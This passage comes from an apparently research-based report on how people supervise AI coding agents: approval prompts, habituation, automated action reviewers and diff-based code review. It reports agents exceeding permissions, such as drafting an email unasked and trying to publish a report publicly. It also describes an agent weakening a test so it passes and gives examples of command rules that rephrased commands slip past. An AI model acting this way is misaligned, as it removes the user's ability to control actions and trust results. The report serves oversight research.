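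Before a run, the users wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, drafted plans with it and divided large jobs into small ones. During the run, most never deliberately read the agent's stated reasoning, and the few who looked at it or at the action log only skimmed. They tended to notice trouble through indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Afterwards, they inspected changes, ran tests and asked for repairs. Because a repair could alter other parts of the code, some felt they had to review everything again after each one.

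The researchers suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Developers who give agents longer tasks may have more reason to watch. The researchers interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

To save time when reviewing finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

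- They treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. But an agent can follow a correct plan and still get a detail wrong, as He and colleagues found.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although tests can only catch the faults they cover.
- They skimmed the output for anything odd. In the fly laboratory, labels shifted by one video frame would have passed this check.
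- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations when there is more work than anyone could check in full. In a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2 percent reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely turned them from a user who benefits from AI into a "maintainer of AI".

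Researchers at the biology laboratory also checked the results, logs and failures after the run. They were testing how well agents perform laboratory tasks, so they set up each run in advance. They put much of their effort into deciding how much of the scientific method to include in the prompt. A short prompt made the agent's assumptions easier to see, while a detailed one risked giving away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

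### Whether experience makes people better supervisors

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approval requests in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

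Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check actions before they happen, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The company also acknowledges other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. And people who dislike working with an agent may give up well before 750 sessions, so those who remain may have differed from other new users from the start.

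Users who interrupt more often aren't necessarily noticing more mistakes. Across all users, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct or inform the agent in about three of every 100 turns. The data don't show how many turns needed this, so three could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

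Frequent interventions are not always a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions suggests that knowing the subject helps people recover from problems during a session. When sessions ran into errors or failed tests, experts still reached verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. The study defined experts by their knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as one. But Claude rated expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether users corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. People who steered well were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the link between expertise and recovery is harder to interpret.

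The usage data show a different style of supervision, but they don't establish that it catches more unwanted actions. Interrupting suits mistakes that unfold slowly, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program. It offers little protection against a deletion that takes a second, which an approval request could have stopped. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test before release. The same style may therefore work less well in other fields.

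Users may not need to watch an agent as closely if it stops to ask them questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can only ask about points where it registers some doubt, so questions might not have saved the rent invoices.

### Following several agents at once

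Running several agents at once divides the user's attention further. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly did this, most often with three sessions at a time. They spread windows across several screens, kept notes on each session and watched for spinning icons to stop. They still lost track of what they had asked for and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. They most often stepped in in response to a finished task, a question, an error or an unexpected delay.

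ParallelPilot collects these signs in one place. Before the work starts, it identifies tasks that would change the same file or depend on each other, and suggests an order. During the work, each task has a card showing whether the agent is running, needs attention or has reported that it is finished. When an agent needs attention, its card blinks and shows its question, which the developer answers in the agent's own window. Short summaries help the developer catch up, and fuller records are available for more detail.

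The researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with ordinary coding tools. They had 20 minutes and six tasks per project. With ParallelPilot, they completed an average of 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2, and the number completed per minute rose by 63 percent. They also rated their experience from 1 to 7:

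| Rating | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Effort of tracking agents | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Participants improved most in their sense of progress and in noticing when an agent needed them. Their knowledge of what each agent was doing improved less, and the change fell just short of significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Their sense of control and their success in redirecting agents did not improve significantly. One participant preferred the ordinary tools, partly because the summaries made them think less hard about the code.

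The study measured speed and awareness without requiring participants to review code or merge it into a project. The researchers checked that the completed tasks corresponded to real changes in the code, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether people supervising more agents let more unwanted changes through.

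## Requests for approval before an action

An approval request holds a tool call until the user answers, so the user has a chance to refuse even a deletion that would take only a second.

### How an approval request works

When the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software checks it against rules. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a manual mode in which commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run immediately. Most actions that change something need approval. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve once, approve and stop further requests for similar commands, or refuse. In most prompts, the user can also add a comment for the agent.

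In risk-based designs, the agent asks for approval only before some actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what it can do. A separate approval policy determines when it must ask, for example before leaving the sandbox or using the network. In other designs, the model decides when to ask. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a computer-use agent emails a designated reviewer when the model judges that it needs confirmation. If nobody answers before a deadline, the run stops.

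A user who clicks "don't ask again" creates a standing permission. In Claude Code, a standing permission for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) applies to every later session in the same project, while one for editing files ends with the session. Users can also write rules that allow an action, deny it or require approval each time. The software applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad ban. It enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, whereas an instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete anything", only influences what the model tries.

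### Consent and acknowledgement

A click on "yes" can be consent, meaning that the user understood what the action would do and decided to let it happen. It can also be mere acknowledgement, meaning that the user saw a prompt and dismissed it to get on with the work. The software runs the command in both cases, but only consent protects the user. The argument that approval requests produce consent, and that consent prevents harm, has four premises:

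1. Dangerous actions trigger a request.
2. The request describes the action intelligibly.
3. The user judges each request on its merits.
4. A refusal leads somewhere useful.

### Whether dangerous actions trigger a request

Rules that match the text of a command can miss the same action in another form. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't stop "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. Settings that users choose for convenience can also cover more than they expect. Claude Code's mode for automatically accepting file edits also runs ordinary deletion commands inside the working folder without asking. In that mode, the agent could delete the bookkeeper's rent invoices without requesting approval.

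Requests that depend on a model's judgement are even less predictable. Microsoft says they may not appear when a person would want a pause, and tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, under a setting called "Needs approval". When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request.

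Users also switch requests off themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, though it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. The two permissions are nearly equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

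*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without approval. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of 21 products in April 2026. They point out that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do and that nothing narrows it again. Some permissions are hard to withdraw even when the user remembers them. Michael and Roesner could not find a way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to revoke its access to a folder during a session.

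### Whether people can understand the request

Approval prompts usually show the command an agent wants to run rather than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to uninformative prompts. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

If the bookkeeper's agent put its clean-up into a script, the approval request might show only "python3 tidy_invoices.py" and the description "Remove duplicate invoices". The command doesn't list any of the eleven files, and the description repeats the agent's mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the company removes such descriptions from the input to its automated check, because a persuasive account from the agent could sway the check's decision. A person asked to approve the command still sees the description.

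People may also read only part of a request. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8 percent of software practitioners said they check which file a request names, and 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title. The researchers suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and how. This would help with the rent invoices, because a bookkeeper who can't judge a script can still understand the warning "cannot be restored".

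### Whether people judge each request on its merits

In the same survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64 percent often did so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions without close review as the rest (61 against 67 percent). Those who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70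 against 43 percent), even after the researchers allowed for how much they used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at requests.

These are self-reports, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured what people do. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, so poor descriptions can't explain much of the result.

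One group of users approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the user. A third group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Who decided | Average number of requests | Excessive actions blocked |
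|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model first, then user | 10.0 | 54% |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 40% |

The rules gave little protection because 81 percent of them were "ask" rules, which postponed the decision until the agent requested approval. People in this group then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. All three groups reported feeling in control.

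An action that goes beyond the task isn't always unwanted. In the group that decided everything, 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of it. A stricter test is whether people approved actions they had objected to before the session began. People who set rules received 56 requests for excessive actions that they had said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

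Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, but users also reject plans to ask for changes, and most single commands are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. To test for carelessness, somebody has to insert a request that should be refused.

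### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic did this in a study it published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a second model to review the agent's actions.

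The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused six that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
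| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6 percent, so adding a person to the check would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their overall detection rate, they would have caught about 16, which suggests that these commands were also harder for people to recognise.

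The study has several limitations. Anthropic ran it on its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about which files mattered. A developer with a month of their own work at risk might refuse harmful commands more than 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic reports detection rates for this experiment but not how often the testers or the check blocked safe commands.

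Yan's participants blocked 60 percent of excessive actions when they made every decision themselves, so 13.6 percent isn't a general measure of human attention. Yan's requests were in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved scrutiny. Anthropic's testers had to pick out one command from a stream of routine technical prompts, which is closer to how people use coding agents. Even so, the study's limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 143 and 937.

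Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

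This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they attempted. The flagged sessions were also not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions containing harm would look lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

### Habituation

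The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during the sessions, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

Habituation is the most likely explanation. With each harmless prompt, users learn that "yes" is the right answer and that reading makes no difference. Research reviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* found the same decline with repeated security warnings. Studies of Android phones found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. One interviewee worried about an agent's requests at first, then noticed that they were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring".

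The fall could have other causes. Testers who approved quickly may have answered more prompts, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

Habituation within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have formed the habit of approving in earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that a test environment was safe. Showing fewer prompts would address only the first of these.

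### What happens after a refusal

Refusing one command doesn't rule out other ways of doing the same thing. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

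When an agent's action fails, the alternative it tries can be worse than the original action. At Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it and asked the user what to do next.

In Claude Code, the agent stops when a user refuses an action without a comment, but if the user adds one, the agent receives it as the reason and can continue. A bookkeeper who refuses the deletion and adds "move them to a separate folder instead" gets a tidy folder and keeps the rent invoices. Refusing without a comment also saves the invoices, but the bookkeeper then has to restart the work, which gives people in a hurry another reason to approve.

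### Automated checks as the default

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 products as of April 2026 and reported that none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This changed within months. In late April, OpenAI released Auto-review, an optional automated reviewer for Codex. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would become the default in most of its other apps on those plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the built-in default for Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that handle protected health data.

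Auto mode first applies the user's rules. It then allows most read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the second model to check. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the contents of files and web pages. Leaving these out makes it harder for the agent or a malicious page to persuade the model to allow an action.

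In the version Anthropic described at launch, a fast first stage gave a yes-or-no verdict on each action and leaned towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasoned about the actions the first had flagged. The second stage cut false alarms on the company's own traffic from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of actions, but the two stages together missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

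In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The check treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It could make the same mistake with the rent invoices. Its default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but it might treat "tidy" as permission, and it can't confirm that the files are duplicates without their contents.

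*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied 90.3 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The paper illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

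The user in this example gets three questions instead of 720 and doesn't review the 713 approved actions before they happen. Claude Code similarly notifies the user when it blocks an action and keeps a list of recent blocks, but it gives no warning when the check wrongly allows an action. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Besides removing the prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to work without asking clarifying questions, which are a second safeguard. In the Excel study by Kumar and colleagues, people revealed more of what they wanted when answering such questions than when reading the plan. A bookkeeper using auto mode may therefore not be asked to approve deleting the invoices or to clarify what counts as a duplicate.

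### Keeping human approval for a few grave actions

The evidence favours automated checks over asking people about every command, but this doesn't mean people should approve nothing. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, requests to let a computer-use agent operate an app still go directly to the user.

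One reason is that the checks most often fail by misjudging what the user meant, and the user knows that best. Wang and colleagues argue that some of this information isn't in the conversation, so even a more capable model couldn't recover it. Another reason is the size of the possible loss. A check that misses one dangerous action in ten may be acceptable for changes that a backup can undo, but not for a large payment or a change to the only copy of a company's records.

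Developers also want to keep some of these decisions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Claude Code allows this through ask rules, which prompt the user even in auto mode. Because these rules match the text of a command, they would miss a deletion inside a script. Giving the agent read-only access to the files is more reliable.

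The main objection to making requests rarer is that people may approve them just as readily. In Yan's experiment, one group saw all 18 requests, while another saw only ten because its model had removed eight routine ones. Seven of those ten deserved refusal, yet the second group blocked slightly fewer excessive actions than the first. The experiment was a single short session, and no study described here tests requests that appear once a week, but the result gives little reason to expect that people will read requests just because they are rarer.

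The content of the request probably matters as well. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check. A request for a serious action could also give users something concrete by including what will change, whether it can be reversed, and a safer alternative. For the bookkeeper, it might read: "Permanently delete 11 rent invoices, February to December? Delete, move to a separate folder, or keep."

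## Reviewing code changes as diffs

The agent usually writes the description in a plan or an approval request, so it can repeat a mistake the agent has made. A diff doesn't have this weakness, because ordinary software produces it by comparing the files before and after the agent's work. Developers have long used diffs to check each other's code, and they now use them to check agents' code.

### How a line diff works

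A line diff compares two versions of a file by looking for their longest common subsequence, the longest series of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, with or without other lines in between. The display marks the remaining lines of the old version as removed and the remaining lines of the new version as added.

Suppose a four-line script tidies the bookkeeper's invoices, and an agent changes it:

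| Line | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `files = list_invoices()` | `files = list_invoices()` |
| 2 | `check_totals(files)` | `sort_by_supplier(files)` |
| 3 | `sort_by_supplier(files)` | `remove_duplicates(files)` |
| 4 | `save(files)` | `save(files)` |

Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i old lines and the first j new lines. L is 0 if i or j is 0. If old line i and new line j are identical, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). Working through the script row by row gives:

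| Old ↓ New → | list | sort | remove | save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **list** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **check** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **sort** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **save** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom-right cell shows that the versions share three lines. Tracing back through the table identifies them as the lines that list, sort and save. Each version has four lines, so one was removed and one added:

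```
  files = list_invoices()
- check_totals(files)
  sort_by_supplier(files)
+ remove_duplicates(files)
  save(files)
```

Practical tools use faster methods, but their results look the same. The tools usually show a few unchanged lines around each change and hide the rest.

A diff compares only text, so its size is a poor guide to how much a change affects the program's behavior. If an agent moves a long function to another part of a file, the diff shows a long removal and a long addition, though the program may behave as before. Changing one character can greatly alter what the program does, but the diff shows only one line removed and one added.

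### How an agent's changes reach the user

Some users review each edit before it takes effect. The agent's software shows the edit's diff in an approval request. These diffs are short, but the user has to judge each one without seeing the finished change.

Other users let the agent edit freely and then compare the result with the last saved version. This diff shows the net effect of the whole task at once, but omits any edit the agent made and later reversed. Automatic approval leaves more of the review until this point.

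Teams usually review changes as pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for review before being merged into the shared code. The agent uploads its version to a site such as GitHub, with a title and a description. The site displays the diff and can run automated tests. Reviewers then comment on particular lines, request changes or approve. A reviewer who didn't give the agent its task may have only the agent's description to explain what the change is for.

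Reviewers can rely on a diff if it contains every change that matters, any fault is visible in the changed lines, there are few enough of those lines to read properly, and the reviewer reads them. Agents make all four conditions harder to meet.

### Changes that the diff leaves out

A diff shows changes only in the files it compares, but a coding agent also runs commands. A command that deletes rows from a live database, installs a program or sends an email may not change any of those files. In the invoice script, the diff shows one new line, `remove_duplicates(files)`. If the agent runs the script to test it, eleven rent invoices may disappear from a folder that the diff doesn't cover, so a reviewer could read every changed line without learning of the loss.

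*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes such side effects as a risk that has no counterpart in reviewing a colleague's code. Developers in the study's workshops sketched a "security cage", which restricts what the agent can do and shows those restrictions to the reviewer. Several people in a wider group who were shown the idea found it unclear or redundant, because developers normally restrict an agent in its own settings. But a reviewer can't tell from those settings which of the permitted commands the agent ran, so the reviewer also needs a record of commands alongside the diff.

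### Faults that the changed lines don't show

A line of code can look correct and still break something elsewhere. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from FastAPI, a Python library for building web services. Its users group web addresses into routers, which can contain other routers. An agent had to add a setting for automatic replies to certain requests. If an inner router left the setting blank, it was supposed to inherit the outer router's value.

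The agent's code included `default=False`. When the library copied an inner router, this line changed the setting from "blank" to "off", so switching it on in the outer router had no effect. The agent had run 11 tests on its work, and all passed. In the diff, the line looks like a harmless fallback. To see the fault, a reviewer would have had to know that "blank" and "off" mean different things and that routers can be nested.

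Even a perfect reader of diffs would probably miss many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected confirmed bugs from real projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. A language model then judged whether each bug was visible in the diff alone. It judged that 46.1 percent were visible in open-source projects, but only 22.8 percent in two very large code collections belonging to one company. Finding the rest required looking at other files, knowing the project or testing the running program. These labels are approximate, since the model sometimes disagreed with human checks.

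### What reviewers read

Suppose an agent can't make a program pass a test that requires an invoice total of exactly 1,250.00, so it changes the test to require only a total above zero. Every test now passes. The change is in the diff and easy to understand, but the reviewer will notice it only if they get that far and are paying attention.

GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, so a folder called "tests" tends to come late. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) cites research showing that reviewers spend more time on the first file they see than on the last. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that test code gets less discussion than the code it tests. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. A reviewer who does this has little reason to open the only file that would show the tests had become worthless.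 Review tools could reduce this risk by listing altered tests first.

### Ordering a diff by what calls what

Gyawali and colleagues designed CG-Diff to show code changes in the order that functions call each other, instead of alphabetically. It finds every function that a pull request changes and records the calls between them. It then starts from each changed function that no other changed function calls, and follows the calls from there. Each starting point produces a group, and the reviewer reads the group's functions in call order, even if they are in different files.

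This works best when the changes are connected. Across 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects, calls linked only 30 percent of the changed functions in the typical pull request, but more than half in about 40 percent of pull requests. The researchers also examined 15 well-connected pull requests by hand and found 110 cases where a reviewer needed to read one function to understand another. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files.

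Seven developers then reviewed one pull request with CG-Diff and another on GitHub. With CG-Diff, they got an overview sooner and could click from one function to the next. On GitHub, they relied on file names and text searches, and one gave up looking for a function. Some found CG-Diff confusing because it repeated a function in every group that used it. One participant thought it had left out changes outside functions, such as those to global settings, but it had attached them to related functions, where they were easy to overlook.

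The researchers told participants that they wanted to see how people made sense of a change, and they didn't count the faults participants found. CG-Diff also organises only the code that changed, so it would help a reviewer notice that two changed functions don't fit together, but it wouldn't point to an unchanged function that the new code breaks.

### Showing changes on a map of the program

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried showing a whole program as a graph beside the agent's chat window. A language model divides the program into about eight parts by what they do, labels them in plain language and draws arrows between those that work together. A part blinks while the agent is working on its files and stays highlighted after a change. The user can open a part for details or ask for a change there.

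Sixteen developers completed three tasks, each building on the last. Half had the graph and half had only the chat. Everyone finished every task, and both groups then took a test of how well they understood the program:

| Median result | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Questions about how parts relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
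| Questions about exact locations in the code (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |

The graph seems to have helped people understand how the parts fit together but made them somewhat worse at knowing where things were. With eight people per group, only the difference in extra minutes was clearly larger than chance might produce. Knowing how parts relate helps people notice when a change breaks something elsewhere, but the study didn't test this directly.

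The study showed that people can follow an agent's changes without checking them. All eight participants who used the graph admitted to accepting some changes without really checking. The agent's work led to 19 graph updates that named the affected parts, but participants looked into one of those parts after only nine of the updates. The researchers had supplied the tests in advance, and participants could see them pass, so they had little reason to look further. Even so, one participant wanted diffs, and another wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see, which would also protect against weakened tests.

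### Matching effort to risk

Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, to design a way to review large code changes made by agents. The practitioners' main complaint was that an agent presents all its code with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts need care and feel they must read everything.

The design has three levels. The first is an overview, such as a diagram or a guided tour of the change. At the second, the tool rates files and lines by risk, and an AI "judge" marks possible problems with traffic-light colours. At the third, the reviewer reads the change in chunks, each the smallest set of edits that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests.

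The researchers showed an animated demonstration to 43 practitioners, a third of whom had taken part in the earlier workshops. The practitioners rated the three levels 3.5, 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 on average, with the chunks scoring highest. Sixty-three percent expected to spend less effort on reviews than with their current tools. Nobody used the design to review real code, so these are first impressions, partly from people who had helped shape it.

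Another weakness of the risk ratings is that they treat code that has rarely changed as risky and code that changes often as safer. A test file that developers edit every week would get a low rating, so reviewers might only glance at a weakened test inside it. Green lights could make this worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that green check marks made people more confident in an agent's wrong answers, and the judge's verdicts also come from a language model.

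### More changes than people can review

Better displays may help a reviewer get through one change, but agents also increase the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. Total volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each had doubled.

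| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments per month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. They may still have read some of those changes carefully before approving them.

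Pull requests with the company's AI label were at least as likely as others to get a human review. After adjusting for size, they received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This suggests that the volume overwhelmed reviewers and that they hadn't simply come to trust AI-written code.

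Pull requests that revert earlier changes made up a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered faults, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady over time. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.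 Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30 percent, though it had been only about 50 percent before coding agents were in use. The results may differ elsewhere.

### Whether reviewers grow tired of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for fatigue in individual reviewers. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Most of the other reviews contained only comments. Comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

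The researchers consider habituation the best explanation, but reviewers may also have approved more because the code improved. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure code quality. Approvals depended more on a reviewer's experience than on the date, but each reviewer gained experience as time passed, so the two effects are hard to separate. In the same repositories, approvals of human-written pull requests fell while approvals of agents' pull requests rose. Reviewers therefore probably had not become more lenient in general, but better agent code would explain the difference as well as habituation would. The drop in comments is ambiguous too, because a reviewer who approves has less to comment on.

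*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, weakens the case for fatigue a little. The researchers expected tired reviewers to write vaguer comments, but none of their four measures declined with experience: variety of words, unpredictability of wording, how often comments mentioned specific code, and how often they asked for action. However, the comments reviewers still wrote can't show how carefully they read the code they didn't comment on. To find out whether experienced reviewers miss more, researchers would have to plant silent defects in agent-written code and count how many each reviewer finds.

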